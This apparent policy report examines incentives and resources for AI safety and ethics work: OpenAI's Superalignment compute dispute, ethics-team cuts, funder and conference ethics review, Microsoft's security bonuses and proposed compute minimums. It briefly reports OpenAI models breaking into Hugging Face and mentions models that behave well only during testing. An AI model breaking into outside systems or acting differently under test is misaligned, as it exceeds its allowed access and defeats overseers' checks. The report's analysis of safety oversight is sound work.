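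In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, but 77% named uncertainty about what responsible use means, and 46% named a lack of resources or tools. These figures are rough, because 27% said they faced no obstacles, so at least 4% must have ticked both "none" and uncertainty.

About 80% of survey respondents had taken at least one responsible step, usually one that required few resources. About 47% had considered or protected data privacy, but only 14% had attacked a system to find its weaknesses. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of six of the eight practices surveyed. The exceptions were privacy and transparency measures, which one person can often take without asking for staff or a later launch date.

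Company policies seemed to matter most for adversarial testing. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing it. If 5% of respondents without a policy did such tests, for example, about 42% of those with one would do them, which is 8.5 times the share rather than 14. The policies may not be the cause, since companies that already test carefully may also be more likely to write them.

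Some interviewees did little because they assumed another team had already checked the product. Separate safety and ethics teams protect specialists from launch bonuses, as the multitask theory recommends, but they can also give everyone else a reason to stop checking for problems. The study is less informative about frontier developers, because it included people who only used chatbots at work, and only half of those surveyed were product managers.

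### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-documented dispute over resources for safety research began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the work a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

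OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. It published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

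A 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, gives figures for the shortfall. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of this came from the oldest and worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she replied that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

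Comparing 2% with 20% exaggerates the gap, because the two percentages have different bases. OpenAI promised a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether this meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant 5% a year, a team receiving 1–2% of OpenAI's current computing power would be on schedule only if that power had grown to 2.5–5 times its July 2023 level. The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could in principle have kept it while giving the team little in the first year, but Murati's reported reply suggests that it had no such plan, and it closed the team after ten months.

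Even an unkept promise can work as a reward for a while. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool". It gave safety researchers who might have left for another laboratory a reason to stay, without OpenAI having to give up any chips.

Internal politics, as well as commercial pressure, may have limited the team's resources. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to chips then got worse, and that the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for it. Another said the problem had existed from the start, which would mean that even having the chief scientist as its leader had not secured the team's resources.

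Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding their team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that by August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo could name eight more people who had left after working on the safety of highly capable AI, including co-founder John Schulman. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

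Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. The terms were not specific to safety staff, but people who left over safety had more reason than most to speak publicly. Altman said that he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

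Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising more rigorous testing of models under development. They put less emphasis on theories for controlling much more powerful future systems. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division to keep them from being isolated. Researchers who work alongside model builders may well spot problems earlier and get fixes adopted more easily. But once their budget is part of a larger one, outsiders and even the researchers will struggle to tell how much money goes to safety.

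Later reorganisations followed the same pattern. In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. The team's work differed from that of Superalignment, which did technical research. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

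In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this in a statement to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The existence of a named team is a poor measure of a company's effort, because a well-known team can have little computing power, as Superalignment did, and specialists spread across several teams could have plenty.

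### Cuts to ethics teams

Ethics teams at other companies have also shrunk or closed, sometimes through layoffs. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed about half its workforce, including nearly all of a team that studied whether its algorithms treated people fairly. The team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, was one of the researchers behind the 2019 interviews on volunteers and performance reviews. Musk said Twitter had no choice because it was losing more than $4 million a day, but that doesn't explain why this team was cut so much more deeply than the company as a whole.

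In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020. Most of the others had moved to different teams in an earlier reorganisation. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had been adding people to responsible AI work there and in its product teams. The ethics and society team had helped product designers apply those rules, so closing it could make the rules less effective even if more people worked on responsible AI overall.

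Google lost both leaders of its ethical AI research team within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files. In early 2024, Google split up a team that reviewed new products against its AI principles and moved most members to its trust and safety division. It said the change would strengthen the work and extend it to more products.

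Journalists are more likely to report the closure of an ethics team than the hiring of one more privacy specialist, so these cases cannot show whether companies employ fewer people on ethics overall. Deng and colleagues found that specialist roles have become more common, which suggests that some of the work moved elsewhere. Still, people choosing a career can reasonably consider that a well-known team at a profitable company can disappear within a few years.

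### Safety's share of company publications

Companies seldom publish staff numbers or computing budgets by team, so some outsiders have looked at their research output. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from the title alone, the probability that each item was about safety. He counted an item as safety if that probability rounded to one, then fitted a trend for each company.

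Safety's share of output appeared to rise at OpenAI, rise slightly at Google DeepMind and fall clearly at Anthropic. Finke thought people might rank OpenAI and Anthropic about equally if they judged only by recent output. This conflicts with Anthropic's reputation as the company most devoted to safety, but the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so two or three posts could noticeably change its result.

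The selection of posts also worked against Anthropic. A reader of Finke's repost on a discussion forum pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. Finke agreed that a new version should include it. The fall could also reflect more posts about products, such as Anthropic's coding assistant, rather than less safety research.

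Another reader pointed out that frontier developers publish much of their safety research but rarely publish research that would help a rival build a stronger model. Better data collection could not solve this problem. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety. If it publishes half of its safety projects and a tenth of the others, the public sees ten safety papers and eight others. Safety makes up 56% of the publications but only 20% of the projects. But Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which makes safety's share look smaller there.

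Counting publications also treats a short blog post and a year-long experiment as equal. Using a broader definition, Strauss and colleagues calculated that safety made up 16% of papers from five companies, and their figure has the same weakness. Both methods can show what companies choose to publish, but not whether they give safety researchers enough staff or chips.

### Where safety teams have more weight

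Some frontier developers now give safety considerable resources, which is a serious objection to the general complaint. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed examined older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants. The reviewers call for research on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because conditions there may differ. An alignment researcher at Anthropic does different work, for a very different employer, than a fairness specialist at a bank, and may have better pay and more influence.

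OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are strong evidence for this objection. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and said it would not charge customers for the extra computing. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI accepted the delay without assurance that a major rival would do the same.

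This 20% is very different from the earlier promise. It applies only to the riskiest work and goes toward monitoring current models, whereas Superalignment was supposed to find ways to control future ones. If the monitoring covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add about 2% to the total. But even 2% would be a large sum for a company of this size, and the pause also cost it something.

OpenAI acted partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which fits Rakova and colleagues' finding that companies mostly respond to outside pressure. But it also acted on its own tests, which suggested on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards for release, as its *Path to Astra* explains. In this case,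 the people who ran the tests could affect the release of a flagship product.

Safety also has support at the top of the company. *An Alien Mind*, a September essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Sutskever held the same post before him, but his seniority did not get Superalignment its chips, so the pause and the monitoring are better evidence of commitment than the essay.

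All these measures concern models that OpenAI already uses or is about to release, where a failure could damage its own business. Gan's argument about computing power implies that companies will reward safety most in such cases. The measures are less useful for judging how OpenAI treats research whose benefits may be years away, such as Superalignment's, and they reveal almost nothing about how it treats ethics staff. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting METR and three other organisations examine its systems from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors will look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so even this unusual access is unlikely to reveal how OpenAI treats people who work on discrimination or privacy.

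## Changing what universities, conferences and grant-makers reward

Outsiders have little say over how a company divides its chips or whom it promotes. Academics set many of their own rewards, so they can change them without waiting for a company or a government. Some funders and conferences have made researchers consider harm before receiving funding or publishing. Others have paid for safety and ethics work directly, and a few have begun to give less credit for publishing many papers.

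### Ethics review before the money arrives

American universities have institutional review boards to protect research participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so many decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects. In 2020, a group at Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's design and first year.

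Researchers who want a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) attach a short statement to their proposal. In it, they describe the project's main risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and how the project's design will reduce them. HAI first selects proposals on merit. At least two academics then review each selected proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a different field, such as philosophy or sociology. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. If the reviewers are worried, the researchers have to reply, and HAI withholds the money until the exchange is over. The review panel can recommend refusing a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

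A team that ignores social harm therefore waits longer for its funding. The review also comes early, when the project is still easy to change. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its own technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

In its first year the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked the teams behind all six large grants and ten of the small ones for further replies, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small grants, panellists raised problems that the applicants had not mentioned. On one large grant, they warned the developers of an AI tutor that a system trained to keep pupils engaged might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The developers promised to test the tutor with diverse groups of pupils.

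In a survey of researchers who had been through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, 58% said it had influenced their project's design, though the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval ran from 37% to 77%. Interviews suggest a more modest effect. Only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, although one of them rebuilt the project around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape their work later. There was no comparison group, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. Everyone surveyed was willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those who hadn't been required to reply to the panel would do so only if it were compulsory, so a voluntary scheme would probably lose many of them.

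Early applicants often made the exercise easier by naming a risk and then arguing that it was unlikely. The ESR responded by requiring specific steps to reduce each risk, but researchers can more easily ignore such promises if nobody checks them later. One team developing a workplace stress sensor promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. The ESR planned to review such commitments in each project's annual report, but the first-year evaluation came too soon to show whether researchers had kept them. Releasing part of the grant only after that review would give researchers a stronger reason to keep their commitments.

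According to a letter from ESR and HAI scholars to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering $67 million of funding, by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). The Stanford Daily reported that the board had also received requests to review projects outside the formal grant process and had begun to expand beyond HAI. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* still included ethics review in the application process.

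The ESR has mostly dealt with ethics. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Loss of control is not among the seven common risks the letter lists. Misuse overlaps with safety research, though. A team building a model to predict whether chemicals are toxic realised, while completing the statement, that someone could use it to design poisons. The team consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR for more help.

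The European Union, a much larger funder, did something similar in Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020. Every proposal considered for funding went through an ethics procedure that began with a checklist that applicants filled in, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Two or more outside experts screened the proposals that needed a closer look.

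The NSF already asks applicants to describe the benefits of their project in a broader impacts statement. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that applicants have little incentive to mention harms when a funder's criteria refer only to public benefit. In their letter, the Stanford group suggested that the NSF ask about harms in the same statement and recruit extra reviewers to assess them. This would add to the reviewers' workload but reach far more researchers than a scheme at one university.

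### Impact statements and ethics flags at conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement on the broader impact of their work, and the statement did not count towards the page limit. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the official guidance was limited, and authors were unsure how reviewers would assess what they wrote. In the 300 statements it analysed, authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, with varying detail and certainty.

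Writing a one-paragraph ethics statement takes a researcher little effort, and the experiments are finished by the time the paper is ready. Authors also had little to gain from describing a serious harm that a reviewer might hold against them. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which examined all the 2020 statements, concluded that a requirement to write them needs better incentives and clearer instructions.

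NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist, which it still uses. Recent versions ask whether the paper discusses possible harms to society, and authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. Reviewers can also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which has more force than a statement because it can affect acceptance. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted several papers on condition that the authors dealt with an ethical problem, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

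The best evidence on whether flags change research comes from ICLR, which publishes its rejected submissions. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) found 2,498 flagged papers, and the annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues traced 446 to later versions and compared each one with the original complaint. In 217 cases, the researchers had changed nothing relevant, and in 153 they had mainly changed how they described the problem. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing identifying details from data or obtaining consent.

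That 17% could be too low or too high as a measure of the flags' influence. The sample excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, as well as roughly 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes during review. Some flags may also have been mistaken, since usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the concern. The figure could be too high because some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

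A closer reading of 25 cases showed how authors can game peer review. They often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Nishi and colleagues also interviewed three authors, one of whom said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers".

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and how they responded. An independent reviewer could then re-examine the problem, and authors would have more reason to fix it because they could no longer escape the complaint by submitting elsewhere. Some might deny that the new paper was a resubmission, which would be hard to disprove because authors often change the title, scope and co-authors between versions. Nishi and colleagues also suggest a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors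 can still change how they collect data. That would bring conference review closer to Stanford's approach.

### Grants and prizes for particular subjects

Money reserved for a subject can affect which project a researcher chooses, whereas ethics review adds a duty to a project already chosen. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million, and computing power, for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The NSF's safety programme of 2023 and 2024 funded work on systems that their designers could show, with high confidence, to be safe. For a professor deciding between two topics, a grant that supports a doctoral student for three years may outweigh a slightly lower chance of publication. Such a grant also suits slow research, because the student gets paid whether or not a paper appears in the first year.

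Funding earmarked for safety doesn't always produce additional research. Suppose a fund spends £15 million on 20 projects, and 15 of the teams would have done the same work with other money. The fund has paid £750,000 per project, but £3 million for each of the five that would not otherwise exist. Where the definition of safety is broad, researchers can easily relabel existing work. Someone who has spent ten years on robustness to noisy data can truthfully call it safety research and change only the title of the application.

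Evidence from medicine suggests that researchers don't readily change direction for money. The economist Kyle Myers found in 2020 that when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics, it took substantial funding to move scientists even a short distance from their usual work. Switching may take less money in AI, where the same programming skills serve many topics. Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from authors with no visible tie to a specialist funder, so many people have evidently moved into the subject, or begun using its vocabulary, without money reserved for it.

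A funder could find out whether its grants draw new people into safety research by tracking the applicants who narrowly missed one. If they go on to publish the same safety research as the winners, the grants mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway. If the winners had never worked on safety before and stay in the field after the money runs out, the grants brought in new people. No such comparison appears to exist for the British or American programme. A narrower call for proposals, such as one for methods of detecting deception in AI agents, would make it harder for applicants to submit work they were already doing, though fewer people would be qualified to apply.

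Prizes avoid part of this problem because they pay for a result instead of a plan. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways of getting an AI model to reveal what it knows. It received 197 proposals and gave $274,000 to 56 of them. An unknown student could win, which is harder with a grant that depends on past publications. But the payments averaged only about $1,400 for each proposal submitted, and entrants had to do the work before they knew whether they would earn anything. Prizes therefore favour people with a salary or savings. A prize decided by a benchmark score also rewards whatever raises that score, and many safety scores rise simply because a model becomes more capable.

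Studies with human participants need a different kind of grant. If a fund gives every project $100,000, a team running automated tests on models has money to spare, while a team planning a $300,000 user study cannot begin. In a survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers named access to participants as a main obstacle, along with time and money. Funders could set budgets according to the method, pay for a participant pool shared by several teams, and offer longer contracts. Researchers might then add a few interviews to a computational project to qualify for the larger sum, so reviewers would need to check whether the research question requires human participants.

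Fieldwork often needs an engineer as well. Majumdar and colleagues cite a study that found 72% of AI projects for social impact never leave research and development. A grant that paid for an engineer would give a doctoral student back months of research time, even if the university's promotion rules stayed the same.

### Judging researchers on fewer papers

Universities have been trying for more than a decade to rely less on simple measures of research. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks institutions not to judge an article's quality by the standing of its journal. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which began in Europe in 2022, asks its members to base assessment mainly on expert judgement and to recognise a wider range of work, such as data and software. Recognising a wider range of work could help safety and ethics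 researchers directly, because a university might then give credit for an audit or a public dataset that never became a conference paper.

Some European institutions now ask candidates to choose a few publications for the committee to read. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main research funders in Germany and the Netherlands limit how many publications applicants may submit. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Each of those committees had someone who still counted papers, and reminding them of the institution's commitment to DORA usually embarrassed them into stopping. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that signing a declaration can at least help the people who want to follow it.

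A limit of three papers reduces the advantage of working fast but doesn't remove it. If one researcher writes three papers a year and another writes one every two years, after six years they have 18 and three. A committee that reads three from each sees the same number from both, but the faster researcher can pick the best three of 18. If the quality of papers varies at random along a bell curve, those three will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations better than that researcher's typical paper. To keep up, the slower researcher's typical paper has to be better than about 92% of the faster one's. Two extra months of checking probably won't improve a paper that much, though years of careful fieldwork may.

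In 2026 a group of theoretical computer scientists proposed a similar limit because AI had made papers much easier to produce. Under their proposal, which Fortnow quotes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026), candidates would choose at most three works from July 2026 onwards for committees to consider, and committees would test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly. Candidates could still submit any number of earlier works, so those who had already published a lot would keep their advantage for several years.

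Fortnow, a former head of department, once asked applicants to upload a single paper and is not sure that the committee always read it. If nobody reads the three papers, members will fall back on the reputation of the conference or the candidate's adviser. Candidates may also misrepresent AI's share of the work once committees start to judge it. Experts often disagree about the quality of safety research, so the outcome for a candidate judged on only three papers depends heavily on who reads them. Longer interviews and more than one reader per paper would reduce the role of luck but take more of the committee's time.

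### Limits on submissions

Conferences have also started to limit submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 a year in 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They feared that reviewers would run out of time and that authors would present AI-generated results they could not explain.

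STOC now limits each author to five submissions and publishes every submission with its authors' names. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Someone who might have submitted eight hurried papers must now choose five that they are willing to put their name to publicly, and at least one author of each must be able to explain it on video.

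Despite the rules, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years and slightly more than the organisers estimated. There might have been even more without the limit, but a limit per author cannot do much when the number of authors grows. Computational Complexity's blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) warns that the limit may hurt students whose adviser has already used all five places, and that the videos may disadvantage people who are not native English speakers. Authors could also have AI write their video scripts, although the post says reviewers would probably notice.

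AI conferences have set looser limits. ICLR allows 20 papers per author for 2027, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded 20 the year before, so the cap affects very few people. Both conferences also let an author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. Qualifying generally requires an earlier publication at a major conference in AI or a related field. This rule will affect more people, since about 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no qualified author. ICLR admits that it may constrain established researchers from other disciplines, who could include a sociologist who studies discrimination by AI and publishes in sociology journals. It would not constrain a newcomer whose co-author qualifies. The rule also gives qualified reviewers an incentive to add their names to papers they did not work on.

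These limits apply regardless of a paper's subject. An author who has to drop three papers will keep the five with the best chance of acceptance. If reviewers prefer results that are easy to score, a study of rare failures may be the first one dropped. Similarly, in the two-task model of speed and safety, a lower reward for speed increases effort on safety only if safety has its own reward.

A hiring committee could combine the two approaches by reserving one of a candidate's three paper slots for work that tests, repairs or audits an AI system. A safety or ethics researcher would have an advantage over someone who had only built faster models. Some candidates would produce a token audit to fill the slot, so the committee would have to read that paper as critically as the other two.

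## Changing pay, budgets and authority inside companies

A chief executive can change a company's rewards faster than a profession can change its own. In 2024, Microsoft's chief executive tied pay to software security after hackers had read the email of senior American officials.

### Microsoft's security bonus

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how hackers linked to China got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The US government had asked the board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate. The hackers forged logins with a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Victims without that licence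 could not trace what the hackers had already done.

The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. It recommended that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, hold senior officers accountable for a public reform plan. It also suggested delaying new features so that they would not compete with security for resources. In the multitask model, the first recommendation raises the reward for security and the second lowers the reward for speed.

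Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that security would sometimes have to come before new features, and the company tied senior leaders' pay to security goals, as Warren reported in The Verge. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual part of each senior leader's bonus. That August, the company added security to every employee's performance review, which influences bonuses and promotion.

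The amount at stake for Nadella was small. *Satya Nadella's wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise*, a reworded news report, puts his cash bonus for the year to June 2025 at $9.56 million. Microsoft's financial results scored 117% of target and his operational assessment 151.67%. These figures fit a target bonus of $7.5 million with a weight of 70% on the financial score and 30% on the operational one:

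$7.5 million × (0.7 × 1.17 + 0.3 × 1.5167) = $9.56 million

If the operational assessment is the individual part that Smith described, security determined 10% of Nadella's bonus, or $750,000 at target. A zero for security instead of the target score would have reduced his total pay, most of which came in shares, by less than 1%. The year before, he had asked for a smaller bonus because of the security failures and received one of $5.2 million, but his total pay still rose by more than 60%.

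Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, attributes the fall to weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business, so it is not evidence that the security measure had much effect on his pay. The measure may still matter because a formal assessment makes directors ask about security every year, and because junior executives with smaller share awards have proportionally more of their pay at stake.

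Nobody has shown that the scheme made Microsoft's products safer. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists security first among three priorities and describes significant progress, but this is the company's own assessment. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of SharePoint servers, which organisations use to share documents, after Microsoft's first fix proved incomplete. This incident doesn't prove that the scheme failed, since Microsoft is an unusually attractive target and much of its code is old. The best test would be to repeat the Board's comparison of Microsoft with other cloud companies. But the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, and no other public body appears to have taken up the task.

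### Paying for AI safety

Managers can base security bonuses on things they can count, such as how many old keys the company has retired and how long engineers take to fix a serious flaw. AI developers could use similar measures, such as the share of models that outside testers examined before release, or the time between an employee's warning and a decision. These measures would reward diligence, but a company could score highly on all of them and still fail to detect a model that behaves well only during testing.

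A bonus based on the number of incidents would be worse, because people who report problems would lower their colleagues' pay. A committee could use its judgement instead, as Microsoft's does. But experienced safety researchers often disagree even about which research proposal is better, so an executive could reasonably see the committee's decision as luck.

An executive may also collect this year's bonus for a model whose faults appear three years later. British banking rules address a similar problem by making banks delay part of senior staff's bonuses and allowing them to recover money years after paying it. An AI company could similarly hold back shares and cancel them after a serious accident. This would do little about the worst catastrophes, which would make the shares worthless anyway, but it could discourage executives from ignoring slower and smaller harms.

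For most employees, promotion matters more than an executive bonus scheme. Product managers told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on releasing products, and a line about safety on the review form may not change that. If 95% of staff receive a satisfactory mark for safety, the mark can't affect who gets promoted. Under a stricter rule, candidates for senior posts would have to show one substantial safety contribution, such as a test that other teams adopted. Managers could also count a product cancelled for good safety reasons as finished work. There seems to be no published trial of such criteria at an AI developer, so their effect on careers is unknown.

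### Reserving a share of the budget

A company can also set a fixed budget for safety, which avoids measuring what each person achieves. In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in Science that companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Later proposals generally don't cover both.

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week, relies on rough labels and leaves out salaries, which may be a larger part of safety spending than of capabilities spending. Even so, raising the share from 6% to a third would be a more than fivefold increase.

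The most detailed proposal would have the US government set minimum shares of computing power that frontier developers must devote to particular uses. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested, as an example, at least 70% for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research. The safety minimum would start lower, perhaps at 5%, while regulators learned how to enforce it.

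Companies could cheat by labeling capabilities research as safety research, and much real research serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from the reserved computing. A company that used the computing to build a stronger model would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But a company might keep its most advanced methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to its real products. Outside auditors could therefore allow some details to stay secret.

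The customer minimum has loopholes too. A developer could sell computing power to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The proposal would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations.

Under a 2026 proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff towards safety, or towards wider use of existing models, once automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk. The proposal would set no permanent minimum. Including staff is sensible because computing power is of limited use without people to plan the experiments, and such people seem scarce, judging by METR's unfilled jobs. A computing minimum would also do little for ethics researchers who need money for interviews and fieldwork. A share of the whole budget, as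 Bengio and colleagues suggested, could pay for both the staff and the ethics research.

None of these minimums is in force. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models, bring in independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. As Gan points out, the accord reserves no computing power for safety.

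### Who should give up the computing power

Reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety leaves less for other uses. Gan models a single developer that can take this computing power from customers, which reduces their service, or from capabilities research, which slows that research. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. At full speed, as in Gan's model of racing laboratories, its AI surpasses top human experts after 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

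Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). If s is the share of computing power spent on safety, each month adds

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/0.05))

to S. The first ½ stands for what the company learns without any dedicated computing, for example by watching how its products behave. With s at 5%, the monthly gain is 0.086, enough to halve the danger in about eight months. Nearly tripling s to 14.8% raises the gain by only 36%, so the danger halves in about six months.

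In the baseline case, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. The value of the service is proportional to the square root of the customers' share of computing, so that share can fall from 45% to 0.45 × 0.885², or 35.2%. Moving the freed computing to safety raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

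Using the same allowance early lowers the chance further, to 51%. The developer first puts more than a third of its computing power into safety, then returns to 5% about halfway through the climb in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against every later danger, and customers give up less at the start, when models are weaker and there is less computing power to share. Capabilities research keeps its 50% throughout, so the plan doesn't delay any new capabilities.

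Each percentage point of computing power taken from capabilities research would delay the finish by about three days. Safety knowledge would have longer to build up before each new capability arrived, so each point would remove 25% more danger than a point taken from customers. But customers would wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that capabilities research releases when it ends. Taking the safety computing from customers now would be the smaller sacrifice if they could use all of that released power immediately, but taking it from capabilities research would be the smaller one if they could use none of it. The two sacrifices would be equal if customers ended up with 63.5% of the total.

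That answer depends on its assumptions. When capabilities research starts with more than 64% of computing power, slowing it is the cheaper choice no matter how much computing customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing expenses went on something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety computing should come from capabilities research. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

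How much customers value extra service matters as much. If value rises with the fourth root of service instead of the square root, taking more computing power from customers soon hurts them badly, and the best constant plan slows research even when customers could use everything it releases. If value rises with the three-quarter power, the computing power should come from customers in both cases.

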